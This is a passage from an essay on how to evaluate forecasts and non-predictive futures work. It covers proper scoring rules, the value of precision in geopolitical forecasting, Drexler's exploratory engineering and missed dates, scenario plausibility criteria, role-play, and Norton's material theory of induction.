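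$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log} = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result, so it is never above zero, and scores nearer zero are better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a 60% chance on Bashar al-Assad losing the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. The Brier score would have been 0.16 if he had lost it, but he stayed, so it was 0.36.

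Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. To see why, suppose someone believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$. The Brier score that they expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term by reporting a different number. The first term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so any departure from honesty makes the expected score worse. For the logarithmic score, the forecaster expects $q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is

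$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which is positive when $p$ is below $q$, zero when they are equal and negative when $p$ is above $q$. The expected score therefore peaks at the honest answer.

Some sensible-looking scoring formulas reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a tournament used the plain distance between forecast and result as the penalty, without squaring it. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but can reduce it to 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Under the Brier score, which squares the distance, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

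The two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Friedman and colleagues relied mainly on the Brier score because 19% of the forecasts they studied were exactly 0% or 100%.

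### Calibration, sharpness and earned precision

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. A better forecaster might say 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and also be perfectly calibrated. These forecasts are much sharper, meaning that the probabilities are closer to 0% or 100%. The mean Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second.

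In 2007 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. This rule gives predictive precision an exact meaning. A forecast is sharp, or precise, if it gives a narrow range or an extreme probability, and that precision is justified if the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that results match the stated probabilities.

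Suppose two people forecast the same ten events. One gives each event a 90% chance and the other gives each 60%. Their mean scores depend on how many of the events happen.

| Forecast for each event | Nine happen: Brier | Nine happen: log | Seven happen: Brier | Seven happen: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | −0.33 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 60% | 0.18 | −0.55 | 0.22 | −0.63 |

The bolder forecaster, who said 90%, wins only if at least eight of the ten events happen, and wins easily if nine do. If seven happen, the cautious forecaster, who said 60%, wins, although both thought every event more likely than not. The equation above explains the Brier scores if $q$ is the share of events that happened. With seven events, both forecasters have the same unavoidable 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and each adds the square of their miscalibration, which is 0.04 for the bolder forecaster and 0.01 for the cautious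 one.

Ten events are too few to show which forecaster is better. If each event had a 60% chance and the events were independent, there would be about a one-in-six chance that eight or more happened, and the overconfident forecaster would then score better by luck.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of precision fits this scheme. They measure precision as the logarithmic score a forecaster would get on average if the forecast were correct. For the two forecasters who gave ranges of four and forty years, these average scores were −1.4 and −3.7, and they become the actual scores if the event falls within the four years. If it happens the year after, the four-year forecaster scores minus infinity because they gave that year no probability, while the other still scores −3.7 if the year is among the forty. A critic can measure a forecast's precision when it is published but has to wait to learn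 whether the actual score matches it.

### How much precision forecasters can use

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman and colleagues open with this story, then ask whether vague wording loses information as well as causing misunderstandings. Many foreign-policy analysts think it does not, because they believe world politics is so complex that the difference between a 60% and a 70% chance is only a difference in gut feeling.

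The researchers took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. To imitate the vaguer language that analysts use, they rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category, then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. They used two categories to represent phrases like "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not, so a forecast of 98% became 75%. Three categories represented low, moderate and high confidence, and seven represented the official list of terms from "almost certain" down to "remote".

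On average, Brier scores became 31% worse with two categories, 12% worse with three and 2% worse with seven equal categories. With the slightly different seven categories that US intelligence adopted in 2015, they became 0.7% worse. Superforecasters' scores worsened far more, by an average of 562% with two categories. The percentage is so large because their original errors were tiny. If an event happens, a forecast of 98% scores 0.0004 and a forecast of 75% scores 0.0625, more than 150 times as much.

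*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft of the same study with 764,448 forecasts and 288 questions, breaks down the losses in accuracy by how long before the closing date people made their forecasts. The table gives the median losses. The short-range columns leave out the easiest forecasts, those of 5% or less made in the last two weeks.

| Rounded to | All forecasters, under 29 days | All forecasters, over 83 days | Superforecasters, under 29 days | Superforecasters, over 83 days |
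|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 42.0% | 11.5% | 757.1% | 62.7% |
| Three categories | 11.7% | 3.3% | 312.3% | 21.0% |
| Seven equal categories | 2.6% | 0.7% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| Seven official categories (2015) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 1.3% |

Precision improved accuracy less at longer range. This is partly because the loss from using coarser categories was measured as a share of the forecast's error, and long-range forecasts had larger errors to begin with. Even so, for ordinary forecasters looking more than 83 days ahead, the loss from using seven equal categories could not be distinguished from zero, while superforecasters still lost some accuracy under every scheme.

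Everyone in the study answered in numbers, so the rounding only simulates what would happen if people used words. Rounding even superforecasters' forecasts to about 11 categories caused no detectable loss on average, so the difference between 62% and 63% probably means very little. Most important for the long run, the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot describe forecasts over several years. The decline within a few months gives a reason to doubt that someone can usefully distinguish a 40% chance from a 45% chance for 2060, but it does not show where the limit lies.

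### Forecasts that outlast the tournament

The main objection to relying on measured accuracy is that the scores for most long-run forecasts arrive too late to be useful. A government that must decide this year how to prepare for advanced AI cannot wait until 2060 to learn whose forecast was best. In Tetlock's own work on political judgment, the longest forecasts covered five to ten years. Forecasts in the government tournaments covered no more than two years, and most covered a year or less.

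Old forecasts whose dates have passed offer some help, but Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many are too vague to score. Even the clear ones may be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Rethink Priorities notes that forecasts made together over a long period are likely to share the same errors, as when the pandemic upset predictions that people had made in 2015 on a wide range of topics.

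Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs raised a version of this objection. They said the study was too short and that the large trends they had identified would eventually prove them right. Collins reports the reply that hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. This is a good reason to doubt any particular hedgehog who makes that claim, but it does not help identify the few who are right.

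To avoid waiting for outcomes, some researchers ask an AI system trained only on older data about events that have since happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how this can go wrong. Suppose a visitor from 2035, who knows the answer, asks whether anyone will discover alien life before 2040. In 2035 the visitor could not yet know that the answer was no, so it must be yes. The paper finds that a significant share of questions in earlier tests allow similar deductions. Search tools can also leak later knowledge, because documents often carry the wrong date and the search software has usually been trained on newer data. A high score on past questions may therefore reflect hindsight, which scoring was supposed to rule out.

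Tetlock proposes scoring long-run claims partly by whether events that should happen earlier, if the claim is right, do happen. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* he describes asking experts for early signs that AI would disrupt white-collar work by 2040 or 2050. One was that the program AlphaGo would beat the world Go champion in 2016, which it did. Tetlock thought this made the larger scenario only slightly more likely. Some other signs had dates as late as 2020, and he judged that the future was coming "more slowly than some people might have thought in 2015".

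The experts gave each sign a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the scenario is coming than if it is not. They gave a ratio of 2.5 to one sign of widespread autonomous robot warfare by 2025, a robot completing an Army land-navigation course without a tether by 2020. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of such warfare, and thinks the robot has a 50% chance of finishing the course if the scenario is coming and 20% if it is not, which gives the ratio of 2.5. The forecaster's estimate of the chance of such warfare should then rise to about 38% if the robot succeeds and fall to about 14% if it fails.

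People can score forecasts about the robot without waiting decades, but the likelihood ratio came from the experts' theory of how robot warfare would develop, and Tetlock says it could be wrong. A forecaster might predict every robot trial correctly and still misjudge what the trials imply about war. People need a theory to choose the signs and weigh them, yet on this view they should distrust such a theory until it has a track record. Tetlock allows that some things can be predicted far ahead where the science is very strong, such as climate change. That is a considerable concession, since nobody has a long list of scored forecasts for the climate of 2100.

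The best reply is that partial scoring is better than none. Two people who disagree about 2060 can each list what they expect by 2030, with probabilities, and the one who does worse must then admit a mistake or explain why those events mattered less than they had thought. Choosing the questions can also be informative. Ngo and Yudkowsky had great difficulty finding a near-term result on which they would disagree, so an observer might not have been able to use their near-term records to decide which of them to believe about the long run. Researchers have begun to gather more direct evidence by scoring some expert forecasts after 25 years and by asking participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament about catastrophes this century.

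## The view that non-predictive work needs standards of its own

Much writing about the future contains no dates or probabilities, so a forecasting tournament couldn't score it. An engineer works out that a machine would run if it were built, though nobody can build it yet. A planner writes three accounts of 2060 without claiming that any of them will happen. A group of officials spends a day playing the governments of rival countries to find out what they would do under pressure. Defenders of this kind of work say that critics who fault it for failing to predict misunderstand its purpose.

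The argument for separate standards starts from the difference between claiming that something will happen and claiming that it could. Whether a rocket could reach orbit already had an answer in 1903, and anyone who knew the right physics could gather evidence about it. Whether somebody would launch one by 1957 also depended on two world wars and the budgets of two governments. So evidence for a claim of possibility is often available decades before the event. Outcomes also test such a claim unevenly, because one successful launch proves that launches are possible, while fifty years without one proves very little.

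Decisions often depend on claims of this kind. A government deciding whether to guard against a new weapon needs to know whether the weapon could work before asking when an enemy might have it.

Anyone whose prediction has failed can say they were only describing a possibility, so defenders of the view need standards that non-predictive work could fail. They have proposed several, and a standard that suits a machine design may be no use for a role-playing game.

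### Exploratory engineering

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, calls his method exploratory engineering. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), Drexler describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to what people will do and when. His subject is machines that would make things by putting molecules exactly where a design requires. He described these machines for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked through the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992).

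His favourite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out in 1903 what a rocket would need to leave the earth. A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. Suppose its mass is $m$ and the gas leaves at speed $v_e$ relative to the rocket. Because momentum is conserved, a small loss of mass produces a small gain in speed:

$$m\,dv = -v_e\,dm$$

Dividing by $m$ and adding up all the small gains, from the mass at launch $m_0$ to the mass when the fuel runs out $m_f$, gives the rocket equation:

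$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_f} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m_0}{m_f} = e^{\Delta v/v_e}$$

By modern figures, reaching low orbit takes a total change of speed of about 9.4 km/s, of which about 7.8 is orbital speed and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance on the way up. The exhaust from burning hydrogen with oxygen leaves a good engine at about 4.4 km/s in a vacuum. The mass ratio is then $e^{9.4/4.4}$, or about 8.5, so a rocket that weighs 8.5 tonnes at launch has one tonne left for its tanks, engines and cargo, which is difficult but conceivable. Gunpowder gas leaves at roughly 1 km/s, which gives a ratio of $e^{9.4}$, or about 12,000, and nobody could build a rocket that was 99.99% gunpowder.

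Small errors in the inputs do not change either conclusion. If the hydrogen engine were 10% worse than expected, the ratio would rise from 8.5 to about 10.7, which engineers could still hope to manage, especially by dropping empty tanks along the way. If gunpowder were 10% better, the ratio would fall to about 5,100, which is still hopeless. In Cotra's forecast, by contrast, a plausible change in one assumption moved the date by many years.

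An exploratory engineer seeks out wide margins of this kind. The aim is a lower bound on what technology could do, so the design can be clumsy as long as it would work. One of the computers in *Nanosystems* does its logic with tiny sliding rods. Drexler expected electronic devices to be faster, but the behaviour of rods was easier to calculate. If one design would perform at level $c$, then the best performance that physics allows, $C^*$, satisfies

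$$C^* \geq c$$

Suppose an engineer calculates that a device would do a billion operations a second, but claims only that it would do at least ten million. The claim would still be true if the calculation were too high by a factor of fifty. A lower bound like this is wrong only if it is too high, whereas a forecast date can be wrong by being too early or too late.

The method is much weaker at showing what technology cannot do, because that requires ruling out every design, while a single workable design is enough to prove a possibility. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) credits Tsiolkovsky with showing that liquid fuels would be good enough and solid fuels such as gunpowder would not. He was right about gunpowder, but chemists later made much better solid fuels, and in 1961 an American rocket that burned only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit.

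Tsiolkovsky's equation didn't give a date either. The first rocket to reach space flew 41 years after he published it. Epoch AI's other success story is Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator. He was about 19 years ahead of the technology. He also expected crews to live on board, which shows that someone can be right about what is possible and wrong about how engineers will do it. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts.

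In a more ambitious example, Stuart Armstrong, who helped sort AI predictions into types, and Anders Sandberg studied self-replicating probes, machines that would land in a new star system and build copies of themselves. According to Epoch AI, they took a probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for taking planets apart, worked through the physics, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Their work on the physics is exploratory engineering, but the timescale also depends on how soon engineers could automate mining and manufacturing in space, which is much harder to derive from physical law.

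Cotra has argued that a year or two after vast numbers of superhuman AI systems begin inventing technologies, those systems will probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology. Epoch AI points out that this depends on how hard those things are to develop, which almost nobody has tried to work out. It proposes that a researcher choose a technology and define it concretely, then state what the AI systems can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. The researcher would then estimate how long development would take, and repeat the estimate with different assumptions about the AI systems. The one public example Epoch AI could think of is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

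Because a superintelligence is hard to predict, the proposal also uses a lower bound on what it could do. If someone showed that a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts, could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter systems could surely do so too, even if nobody can say how they would think. The argument does not work in reverse, because a task that would defeat expert-level systems might still be easy for better ones. Epoch AI thinks a negative result would still be useful, since people could then argue about which ability would make the difference.

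These estimates would be conditional forecasts as well as claims about possibility. Someone who distrusts unscored forecasts can ask why "With these AI systems, nanotechnology would take three years" deserves more trust than the rest.

### Scenarios and plausibility

Physical law rules out very little of what people might choose to do, so scenario writers need a different test, usually plausibility. Plausibility differs from probability, although in everyday speech "plausible" often means "fairly likely". Suppose a ministry commissions twenty detailed scenarios for 2060, at most one of which can come true. Their probabilities add up to at most 100%, so the average is at most 5%, yet all twenty could be plausible. Adding a twenty-first would lower that maximum average without making the others less plausible. Adding detail to a scenario also lowers its probability, though it often makes the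 story easier to believe.

If plausibility is not a degree of probability, it has to be some kind of minimum standard. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, in *Future value change*, sets one for claims about how moral values might develop. He starts from John Danaher's example of a world in which people think the only good thing is the pleasure of scratching their knees. Nothing we know strictly excludes such a world, but nothing supports it. Hopster calls a possibility realistic only if it is compatible with what we know and has some positive support, such as a precedent or a well-understood mechanism that could bring it about. For example, the mass extinctions and rapid temperature changes in the geological record are a reason to take radical long-term effects of greenhouse gases seriously.

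Precedent alone would be too narrow a test. Hopster notes that people clearly articulated and widely endorsed sustainability as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Someone in 1900 who allowed only values with a long history would have left it out. In such cases, the mechanism by which values change is more useful than precedent. If societies tend to develop moral rules in response to shared problems, a scenario writer can ask what problems are coming and what new rules they might provoke.

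Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller (2015), in *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research*, set a standard stricter than Hopster's in one respect. They call a future possible only if a causal chain or storyline connects it to present evidence, even if that evidence is only a faint early sign. Without that connection, it is an "abstract possibility". A pandemic from an undiscovered virus would easily pass Hopster's test, because pandemics have happened before. Under the stricter rule, its status depends on whether the history of earlier pandemics counts as present evidence. It should count, because otherwise planners following the rule would ignore some of the best-supported dangers they face.

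Kuusi and colleagues also ask what makes a whole collection of scenarios good. They call the collection and the connections between its parts a futures map, and give six criteria for comparing two maps of the same topic. Each criterion applies when the maps are otherwise equal.

| Prefer the map that | Nearest of the six criteria for theories |
|---|---|
| includes more futures that might matter to its users | Scope |
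| better identifies the futures that matter most | None |
| fits more of the relevant facts into its causal stories | Explanatory power |
| accounts for more facts per scenario | Simplicity |
| more of its users understand | Fruitfulness, in part |
| is better understood by the users who do understand it | Fruitfulness, in part |

Kuhn's warning that criteria conflict applies here too. Suppose a map uses five scenarios to account for thirty facts, an average of six per scenario. Adding a sixth scenario that accounts for no further facts widens the range of futures but lowers the average to five. Kuusi and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and think it can sometimes help. They also hold that adding a new, relevant path makes a map more valid even before anyone has examined the path critically. This seems too generous, since a writer could then make a map more valid by padding it with extra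 paths.

Their logic shows where the problem comes from. They treat the map as a claim that one of its futures will occur:

$$P_1 \vee P_2 \vee \dots \vee P_n$$

Each added future can only make this claim more probable, because it gives the claim another way to be true. But it also makes the claim less informative, and a map that included every future would be certainly true but useless. Their own example from meteorology supports narrowing the map instead. Forecasters in the 1950s offered many possible courses for the next few days' weather, and today's forecasters, with better data and models, offer far fewer. A good map should leave out any future that the evidence can exclude.

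The last two criteria concern users' understanding. Kuusi and colleagues count them towards a map's validity, and say that two maps can be compared objectively only if they serve people with the same interests. But a scenario is no less possible when its users misunderstand it. In van Fraassen's terms, these criteria give reasons to use a map rather than reasons to believe what is in it.

Without probabilities, it is hard to choose between precautions when money is short. Hopster argues, by analogy with climate policy, that under deep uncertainty it is more useful to identify which of the most harmful outcomes are realistic than to estimate how likely each one is. That works well for deciding what to investigate. But a department that can afford only one of two precautions, against dangers that are both realistic and equally harmful, still has to judge which danger is more likely. Kuusi and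 colleagues address this by multiplying how desirable a future is by how "accessible" it is, given the resources and uncertainties involved. Accessibility works much like probability here, so they have not really avoided using it.

### Role-play and participation

In a role-play, the players produce the scenario. The organisers set out a starting situation and rules, assign each player a role, such as a government or a company, and let them act in turn. Military planners have long used war games to see what strategies emerge when opponents respond to each other. A single author writing both sides easily overlooks such responses.

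Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, compares nine ways of exploring the future of AI, including novels, surveys of experts, extrapolated trends, video games and role-play. Novels allow unlimited imagination, but writers need to entertain, and few readers or critics hold them to account for misleading pictures of the future. Surveys show what experts think but not why. Workshops that bring experts and the public together can give policy a legitimacy that experts alone cannot, but they take a lot of money and time. Role-play allows people with different knowledge to explore a future together, though gaps in what the players know can derail the session, and the results depend heavily on who runs it. Avin found few realistic role-plays about AI at the time, so he and others developed one, called *Intelligence Rising*.

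Suppose that players in a game run two rival AI companies, and in eight sessions out of ten they skip a safety test to avoid falling behind. The sessions show how people with ordinary motives could end up skipping the test, each responding sensibly to the other. They do not show that real companies have an 80% chance of skipping it, because the players have less at stake than real executives and the organisers chose the rules. The organisers can run the game again with an inspector added. If the players then keep the test, the comparison gives some evidence about what drove the behaviour, at least among people like the players.

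Avin suggests judging the whole range of stories about AI rather than each one separately. Readers tend to focus on visions of paradise and disaster, so a modest story about outcomes in between may be valuable because few others cover them. Kuusi and colleagues say something similar about maps. On Avin's approach, whether a scenario is worth writing can change from year to year, depending on what other stories already cover.

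The three kinds of work therefore use the six general criteria quite differently.

| Criterion | Exploratory engineering | Scenarios | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Changes: a design with fewer effects to calculate leaves fewer places for error | Changes: a few scenarios account for many facts | Changes: players can learn the rules |
| Explanatory power | Lapses: a design need not explain any past event | Applies to the causal story that starts from the present | Changes: players can say why they acted as they did |
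| Scope | Changes: the result matters for many technologies | Changes: the set covers futures that differ in important ways | Changes: the parts cover the people whose choices matter |
| Consistency | Applies in full, above all to agreement with known physics | Applies within each scenario, but scenarios may contradict one another | Applies to the rules and the starting facts |
| Precision | Applies to performance but lapses for dates | Lapses for probabilities, but the steps must be definite enough to criticise | Lapses |
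| Fruitfulness | Applies | Applies | Applies, and carries most of the weight |

Consistency changes least in non-predictive work, and it is the easiest criterion for a critic to use today. Anyone who finds that a proposed machine would break a conservation law has immediately refuted the proposal. Precision changes most, because a writer who offers three scenarios gains nothing by pretending to know the year in which each would happen.

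### Judging the process instead of the product

Some futures researchers prefer standards for the research process to standards for its results. In 2010 seven members of the *Netzwerk Zukunftsforschung*, an association of futures researchers in German-speaking countries, began drawing up a list of such standards, and ten more experts later helped turn it into a handbook. As Kuusi and colleagues report, the list requires researchers to state their aims, choose suitable methods and have a sound theoretical basis. Other people must be able to follow every step of the reasoning and dispute it. Researchers must also make clear that their images of the future are constructions from present knowledge. Readers can check nearly all of these requirements as soon as a study appears.

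A theory of knowledge called reliabilism offers a justification for judging work by how it was produced. In the 1970s the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a dog in daylight is justified in believing it is there, even if they could not explain how vision works. A social version of the theory applies the same test to institutions such as peer review. On this account, a futures study could earn trust because of the methods, participants and institutions behind it, well before anyone could check its claims about 2060.

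Judging the process would treat Bell's dam engineers fairly, since good methods led to their warning and the warning prevented the disaster. It would also discourage people from admiring lucky guesses. But it doesn't explain how anyone could know that a process is reliable. We trust eyesight because we can compare what people report seeing with what is there. Nobody can make that comparison for a workshop about 2060 without waiting, and judging the process was meant to avoid the wait. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference shows the risk, since it was prepared methodically and was still far too optimistic.

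One partial substitute is to check whether separate teams using the same method reach similar results. Jerome Glenn, who edited a standard collection of futures methods, argued that groups with different values and knowledge will get different results from the same method, and gave this as one reason that futures research is not a science. Kuusi and colleagues reply that this objection makes little sense once the customers of the study are specified. The reply is not convincing, because two teams working for the same ministry could still disagree about which futures are possible, and the ministry would want to know why. Another partial substitute is to check whether earlier studies that used the same method included what later happened. That would again make accuracy part of the test, but the test would be less demanding than a tournament, since a scenario set only has to include the right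 outcome.

The case for procedural rules is strongest where they make errors easier to find. The rule that outsiders must be able to follow each step does this, and it would have suited Cotra's report too, even though that report was a forecast. Requiring many disciplines to take part may also help, but someone would need to show that it does.

### Drexler's dates and his designs

Drexler is a good test of this view because he gave dates as well as designs. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), he predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers, which would work roughly like fast 3-D printers with atomic precision, would exist in 30 years. In a 1993 *Wired* prediction, included in a collection at Elon University, he expected devices to shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, so that a million of that day's supercomputers would fit in a pocket, but no phone sold in 2015 came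 close to that.

In 1995 Drexler and six others from the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists, gave dates for a list of future inventions that included indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. Maxwell Tabarrok's *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023) introduced a retrospective on their answers. A critic who cites the retrospective says that Drexler did worst of the seven, predicting complete assemblers, the revival of people frozen after death and the uploading of human minds by 2026. None of these exists. Drexler had one notable success, a 1986 forecast that a global hypertext system would be available within a decade.

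His critics ask why anyone should trust his imagination when his vivid and persuasive picture of the future has turned out so badly wrong. His defenders answer that he has almost entirely stopped giving dates, and that people should read him to learn what could be built. They add that if most of these things arrive in the next thirty years, his timing will have been off by only a factor of two.

Probability theory helps to show what they disagree about. Let $q$ be the probability someone gave to assemblers being feasible before the deadline passed, and let $r$ be the chance that somebody would have built them by then if they were. If they are not feasible, nobody could have built them. Once the deadline passes without any, the probability that they are feasible should fall to

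$$\frac{q(1-r)}{1-qr}$$

Suppose someone was initially 80% confident that assemblers were feasible. If they gave feasible assemblers a 10% chance of arriving on time, the missed dates should lower their confidence to about 78%. If they gave them a 50% chance, it should fall to 67%, and if they shared Drexler's optimism and gave them a 90% chance, it should fall to 29%. So the more someone believed the dates, the more the missed dates should count against the designs. A defender can still claim that assemblers are possible by saying that the schedule was never realistic, but then has to concede that Drexler was a poor judge of schedules.

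*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* in effect argues that $r$ was low, for reasons unrelated to physics. Drexler had assumed that some government could still carry out projects like the Manhattan Project, but the post argues that the United States had this ability only from about 1940 to 1969. Private investors were unlikely to take over, because the research might take 10 to 20 years and the profits would be hard to capture. Universities showed little interest. This explanation may be right, but it was made to fit the failure after the fact. It would be more convincing if the same theory of institutions had correctly predicted what became of other large projects.

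Critics can also examine the designs directly, as the view requires. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work because the "fingers" needed to handle single atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that he had proposed no such fingers, and that living cells already build molecules with molecular machines. Both were arguing about chemistry and could do so without waiting for a deadline to pass. Cells show that some molecular manufacture is possible, but not that a machine could make the much wider range of products Drexler had in mind.

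The wider record is unclear. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, based on many old predictions, that futurists have been far more accurate about what would be feasible than about when, so long as they respected known physics. Dan Luu, who examined old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, judges futurists much less favourably. Feasibility claims would be hard to count fairly, because any design that somebody has built counts as a success, while one that nobody has built usually remains undecided. The count would therefore be biased in the futurists' favour.

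Hanson calls Drexler one of his heroes and accepts nearly all of his physics, but objects to the conclusions Drexler drew from it. He thinks little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, and he agrees that mature nanotechnology would have definite economic effects, such as factories not much bigger than their products and costs close to those of energy and raw materials. But he points out that technology could get there by improving at its present rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia. Drexler wrote as if the change would come suddenly and perhaps soon, and in Hanson's view his only argument for this was that mature nanotechnology would do things quickly. Jet planes can circle the world quickly too, but that didn't mean the first industrial country could conquer it.

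Hanson guessed in 2013 that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that one to three centuries remained. (Simple proportion gives roughly 60 to 240 years.) A reader replied that this assumed human minds would do the work, and that sophisticated machine intelligence could make it go much faster. Under Epoch AI's proposal, people could calculate the effect by estimating how much a stated number of AI systems would shorten the work, and which experiments would take just as long with any number of them.

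Another objection is that a consistent design shows little if nobody knows how to build it. The problem is acute for assemblers, because the obvious tool for making the first one is another assembler. By the standard of Kuusi and colleagues, a machine with no causal chain leading to it from present evidence is only an abstract possibility, however carefully someone has checked its physics. The US National Research Council was similarly cautious in *A Matter of Size* (2006), which concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds and error rates such manufacturing would attain, and called for experiments.

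Tsiolkovsky had no complete path either. In 1903 nobody knew how to pump liquid oxygen into an engine fast enough or keep the engine from melting, but his equation was still correct and useful. Later engineers used it to work out what exhaust speed to aim for. Drexler's defenders can fairly claim the same kind of value for *Nanosystems*. The objection is stronger against anyone who moves from "physics permits this" to "we could have this by 2060". To support the second claim, they would need to identify a sequence of tools, each of which people could make with the one before, and most of the evidence would have to come from the laboratory.

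## The view that the criteria add no support of their own

Drexler's critics wanted laboratory evidence as well as a consistent design. John Norton, a philosopher of science, makes a similar demand of theories in general. He argues that when scientists prefer a theory because it is simple or explains a great deal, their real reasons are particular facts about the subject, and "simple" is shorthand for those facts. Without such facts, the preference does not support the theory. Someone who defends a claim about 2100 as the simplest available therefore has to explain what makes the simplest claim the most likely.

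### Norton's argument

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, which first appeared in 2003, Norton denies that any universal rule justifies induction, the step from observed cases to new ones. Chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can safely conclude that all bismuth does, but finding that a few lumps of wax melt at 60°C doesn't justify the same conclusion about all wax. The two arguments have the same form, but bismuth is an element, and pure samples of the same element melt at the same temperature, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton calls his theory material because the support comes from the subject matter, not the form of the argument.

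People often treat it as a universal rule that, of two hypotheses that both fit the evidence, the simpler is more likely to be true. Norton (2021), in *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, argues that this rule has no definite content. One version recommends assuming as few things as possible, but nobody has a general way to count them. A gas described as a continuous fluid can be counted as one thing or as infinitely many parts, so it can seem either simpler or less simple than a gas of about 10^24 molecules. Another version recommends the simplest description, but that depends on the language. If a scientist replaces x with z, the angle whose sine is x, the very simple relation y = x becomes y = sin z, which no polynomial of finite length expresses exactly.

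So when an appeal to simplicity succeeds, something else must explain the success. A line of alternating left and right footprints on a beach could come from one two-legged bird or from two one-legged birds hopping in turn. Everybody chooses the single bird, which is the simpler hypothesis. Where dozens of tracks cross, a single bird is again the simplest hypothesis, but most people would choose a flock. People make both choices because they know that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common.

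Norton's example from astronomy works the same way. The theory of gravity implies that a body moving freely around the sun follows the curve

$$r = \frac{L}{1+e\cos\theta}$$

where r is its distance from the sun, θ is the angle from its closest approach, L sets the width of the curve and e sets its shape. The curve is an ellipse if e is below 1, a parabola if e is exactly 1 and a hyperbola if e is above 1. When nineteenth-century astronomers discovered a comet, they first tried to fit a parabola to its positions. If that failed they tried an ellipse, and then a hyperbola. They did not begin with a straight line, the usual first choice of someone who wants a simple curve. They began with a parabola because most comets have very elongated orbits and are visible only near the sun, where a long ellipse looks almost exactly like a parabola. Norton suggests that they tried the ellipse next because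 a comet on an ellipse keeps coming back, so people have more chances to see it.

Whether explanatory power supports a hypothesis also depends on the facts. In 1845 John Adams and Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus as the pull of an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune the next year. Le Verrier later gave the same kind of explanation for irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed. His explanation failed because Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong. In 1915 Einstein's new theory gave the right motion for Mercury without an extra planet.

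The case of Mercury also raises a difficulty for Norton, who insists in a later book that the claims behind an inference must be true. Le Verrier had excellent reasons to believe that Newton's law was exact, but it is not, so on Norton's account his inference lacked the support he thought it had. If astronomers could be mistaken about how well their inferences were supported, forecasters of AI can be too, and much more easily.

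Another of Norton's arguments applies to forecasts based on a theory's past success. He joins two unrelated claims, A from astronomy and B from economics, into the hypothesis "A and B". The hypothesis implies A, and observation confirms A, but this gives no support to B. Likewise, an accurate account of computing since 1960 supports a claim about 2100 only if some fact connects the two.

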